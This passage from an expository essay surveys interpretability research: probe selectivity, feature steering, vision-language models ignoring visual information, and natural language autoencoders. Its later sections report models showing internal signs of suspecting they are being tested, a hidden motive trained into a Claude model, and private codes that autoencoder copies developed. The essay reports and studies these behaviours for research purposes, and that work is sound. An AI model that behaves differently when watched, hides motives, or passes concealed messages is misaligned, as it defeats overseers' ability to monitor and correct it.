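Even on new text, a probe's accuracy may partly reflect what it has learned for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. No language model has learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones its selectivity. These are their results for ELMo, a language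 model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was hardly better than the linear one at predicting real tags but much better at memorising random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing results with those for random tags can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because that layer made individual words easier to recognise.

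Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects, just as the engineer's meter could read a supply voltage that had no effect on the boiler.

### Replacing Texas with California

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes its standard for such tests from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that misdescribed how it added two numbers. Lindsey's team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of its features suggested that it first activated a feature for Texas and then used that feature to reach the answer, Austin.

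To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and activated one for California in its place. The model answered "Sacramento". Almost any large disturbance might have stopped it from answering "Austin", but a random one would be very unlikely to produce the capital of California.

As in the addition example, the features belong to a substitute network, so they may not exactly match the original's parts. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, and a seriously misleading substitute would probably have predicted changes that did not occur. The main drawback is that each graph takes a great deal of human work, while a widely used model answers billions of prompts, as Šekrst and Geld point out.

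### Visual information that the answers ignore

Vision-language models answer questions about images. Researchers have decoded information from them that the models apparently neither use nor report. Usually, a vision encoder turns the image into activations, a projector converts these into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model writes the answer.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares vision-language models with their own visual encoders on six visual tasks. Four encoders were each paired with the language model Vicuna and were not changed in the process. In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and another has four candidates. To read the encoder directly, the researchers compared its activations at the marked point with those at each candidate and chose the most similar. Reading the encoder required training only for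 the depth task, so a powerful probe cannot explain the encoders' results on the other five.

The table shows the share of correct answers with DINOv2, the encoder that did best on five of the six tasks.

| Task | Encoder read directly | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point under different light or from another angle | 82% | 17% | 25% |
| Match parts of similar objects, such as two animals' left legs | 54% | 23% | 30% |
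| Match parts with the same function, such as handles | 41% | 16% | 15% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 89% | 65% | 60% |
| Find the picture in the same art style | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Find the image showing a different object | 60% | 32% | 31% |

Chance accuracy was 25% in the three matching tasks and 50% in the depth and art style tasks. The whole model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one, except in depth and art style, where the real image helped slightly. It also chose each answer about equally often in both cases. A better encoder did not help either, since DINOv2 never produced the best whole model.

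To find out where the problem arose, Fu and colleagues applied the same direct readings to later layers. The visual information mostly survived the projector and the language model, although some of it declined sharply in the last layer. Improving the prompt by training a few extra input vectors helped only slightly. They then trained each of the three parts separately on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks, so the main weakness seems to be how the language model uses the visual information.

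However, the comparison favours the encoder. The researchers gave the direct reading the locations of the points to compare, while the whole model had to interpret the question and find the marked points itself. After training, the language model attended more to the points and their labels, so part of its original difficulty may have been finding them. The same kind of mismatch made it hard to compare judgements and grasps in Aglioti's illusion experiment.

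*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that models sometimes use information from a picture for part of the calculation and then override it. The study tested two Qwen models on pictures with an unfamiliar count, such as a drawing of a five-legged dog, and the models often gave the familiar number. In 49.8% of these errors by the smaller model and 62.5% by the larger one, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. Later layers then favoured the familiar count. The researchers used small networks as probes and looked across many layers, which gave them several chances to find the true count. This is less of a concern because they counted only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on new examples.

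Other studies describe similar gaps for documents (*Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, 2026) and for diagrams (*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, 2026). *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 images that could be changed with little effect on a model's answer, and found that linear probes could still detect the change from the encoder's activations. The researchers kept both versions of each image together when dividing the data for training and testing, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a picture from its training.

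If the information is present, making it more prominent should help. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the deeper layers of several models attend to the relevant part of an image even when the models answer incorrectly. Highlighting that part made the models more accurate without further training.

Some visual errors have other causes. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders and compared each probe with 1,000 versions trained on shuffled answers. The probes recovered counts and local structure well, but they rarely recovered a complete answer to the harder three-dimensional problems. The encoders may lack some of that information, or hold it in a form that linear probes cannot read.

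### Turning an activation into text and back

A probe can find only what a researcher thought to look for. The Jacobian lens doesn't have this limit, but it produces only single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in sentences. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed version is ordinary text.

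The method uses two altered copies of the model under study, which itself stays unchanged:

1. The researchers take an activation from the original model, typically about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. They insert it into the first copy, the verbalizer, in place of one of the tokens in a fixed prompt. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, without seeing the activation, and produces an estimate of the activation.
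4. The training program measures the squared distance between the estimate and the original. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error, and adjusts the verbalizer to make descriptions with smaller errors more likely.

Reducing the error does not require readable text. Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. Later training also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries.

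To measure how well the rebuilding works, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the estimate, *h̄* the average of the activations, and E the mean over many examples. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect estimate gives 1. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to that average is 0.5. If the estimates are (0.7, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9), the squared errors are 0.13 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.115. The FVE is 1 − 0.115/0.5, or 0.77.

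Initial training on summaries typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. These figures are not the share of statements in the descriptions that were true. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three, yet its descriptions did best on four of the five tests for information the researchers expected to find. Differences between the models may explain part of that result.

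### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to change what a model wrote. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before it had written any of that second line, the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

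To test this, they edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave a direction, Δ, which they added to the original activation at the line break:

*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖Δ/‖Δ‖

*α* sets the size of the change relative to the activation. When *α* was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructor's version did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

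The experiment shows that the edited direction can affect the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the model had been using a plan, because adding a pattern for "mouse" might make that word more likely anywhere. Another experiment partly avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change, even though the edit did not specify a number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

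Šekrst and Geld add that the edit may have acted like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. If so, the experiment shows that the model's state at that point can affect its choice, but it doesn't show that the state was the belief about rewards that the researchers suggest.

### How the researchers check the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false details. One description for the couplet quoted a sentence about painting in a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme of a text were more often true than specific ones, and that true statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

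Researchers read descriptions of a network's internal states for repeated themes, which they treat as hypotheses to check by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case where it replied in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian even at points before the user had mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

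In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A graph of the model's features, made with a separate method, supported this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, repeats the advice to look for themes and confirm findings independently. It also presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld object that this invites readers to treat the method's descriptions as testimony, a reading that the more careful technical paper does not support.

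### Identifying a state without describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld mainly object that rebuilding an activation accurately from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify it. In one of their examples, the description is that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the explanation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would leave the score unchanged. Anderson's argument about behaviour is similar, because there too very different accounts can pass the same test.

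They are right about what the score measures, but true descriptions could still be the easiest to rebuild from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements harmed the rebuilding more than deleting false ones. However, the trend was noisy and concerned only statements about the input text. Nobody tested the disputed statements, which are about what the model was doing.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much the score depends on details. Using a public autoencoder for a Qwen model, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific statements with false alternatives, one at a time. The descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 for rebuilding the activations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a statement clearly reduced the score in only about 2% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because the same approach detected a topic known to be in the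 activations only 28% of the time. Still, the general subject of the text seems to contribute far more to the score than its details.

Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the two copies developed private codes, in which the reconstructor used false wording as a signal. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored that wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing, reordering and translating descriptions, and found little sign of them. Their test is evidence against codes based on exact phrasing, but a code that uses one ordinary word to stand for another could survive a paraphrase. A separately trained reconstructor would be a better check.

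Other results suggest that rebuilding an activation well and describing it well are different goals. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a similar method by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their measures of useful content improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about how a model had solved mathematics problems and when a book had been written, even though the rebuilding kept improving. Rewarding true statements and penalising false ones made the descriptions more accurate when done for a short period at the end of training, but made them vague when done throughout.

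The criticism matters most where researchers have no other way to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the method to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested when its output does not mention this. According to Anthropic, such signs appeared in the descriptions for 26% of problems in a well-known coding test and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and more or less common when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested.

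These checks show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld reply that this difference could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also showed the signs, and both were about designing tests, so the measure can respond to the topic of a conversation. Researchers could separate the effects of style and belief with prompts that look artificial but give the model good reason to believe the user is real.

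Šekrst and Geld suggest checking a statement about a state's role by editing the statement, as in the rhyme experiment. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the score does not support the statement. If it changes, researchers can apply the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the statement predicts.

### Does the text reveal the model or only its input?

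A description may also be true without revealing anything about the model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied two earlier ways of turning activations into text. One inserts an activation into a copy of the model with no extra training, and the other trains the copy to answer questions about activations. A typical test question is about the currency of a country mentioned in the input.

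With a Llama model, the trained method answered 64% of such questions correctly and the untrained one 38%. The same model scored 64% when given the input text without activations. With a Ministral model, using the text alone gave a higher score than either method. Good scores on these questions therefore do not show that a verbalizer has revealed anything beyond the input.

Li and colleagues then taught a model invented facts about invented people, so that a verbalizer could learn the facts only from the model's activations. Both methods scored zero. In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned the facts and the model under study had not. The methods now gave the invented answers 12 to 50% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But even the guesses must have come from the verbalizer's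 own knowledge, because the other model had never learned the facts.

Some of the same doubts apply to natural language autoencoders, which these experiments did not include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on their five tests. In a separate test, they looked for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Automated auditors found it in 12 to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on its own training instead of reading the motive from the activations. Its descriptions could help an auditor either way, but they would show that the method can read activations only if they were based on them.

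*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a verbalizer can read a model's states. The researchers studied models trained to keep a word secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model, turned the difference into text, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. Training the autoencoder on such differences improved the results even for altered models it had not seen in training, whose secrets the verbalizer could not simply have learned.

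Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, when a book was written or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the clues were in the text. Qwen's activations contained information about the writers that it could not report well when asked.

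This would be limited accessibility if Qwen also used the information. Bazzani and Mossing chose facts that should help a model predict the next word, but they did not test whether changing the information would change Qwen's predictions.

Bazzani and Mossing did study causes in another test. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered the last question incorrectly, a judge read a description of its activation and decided whether the mark had misled it. To find out whether the mark had mattered, they removed it and asked the question again. Improvements to the autoencoder that helped on most other tests did not help here. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.
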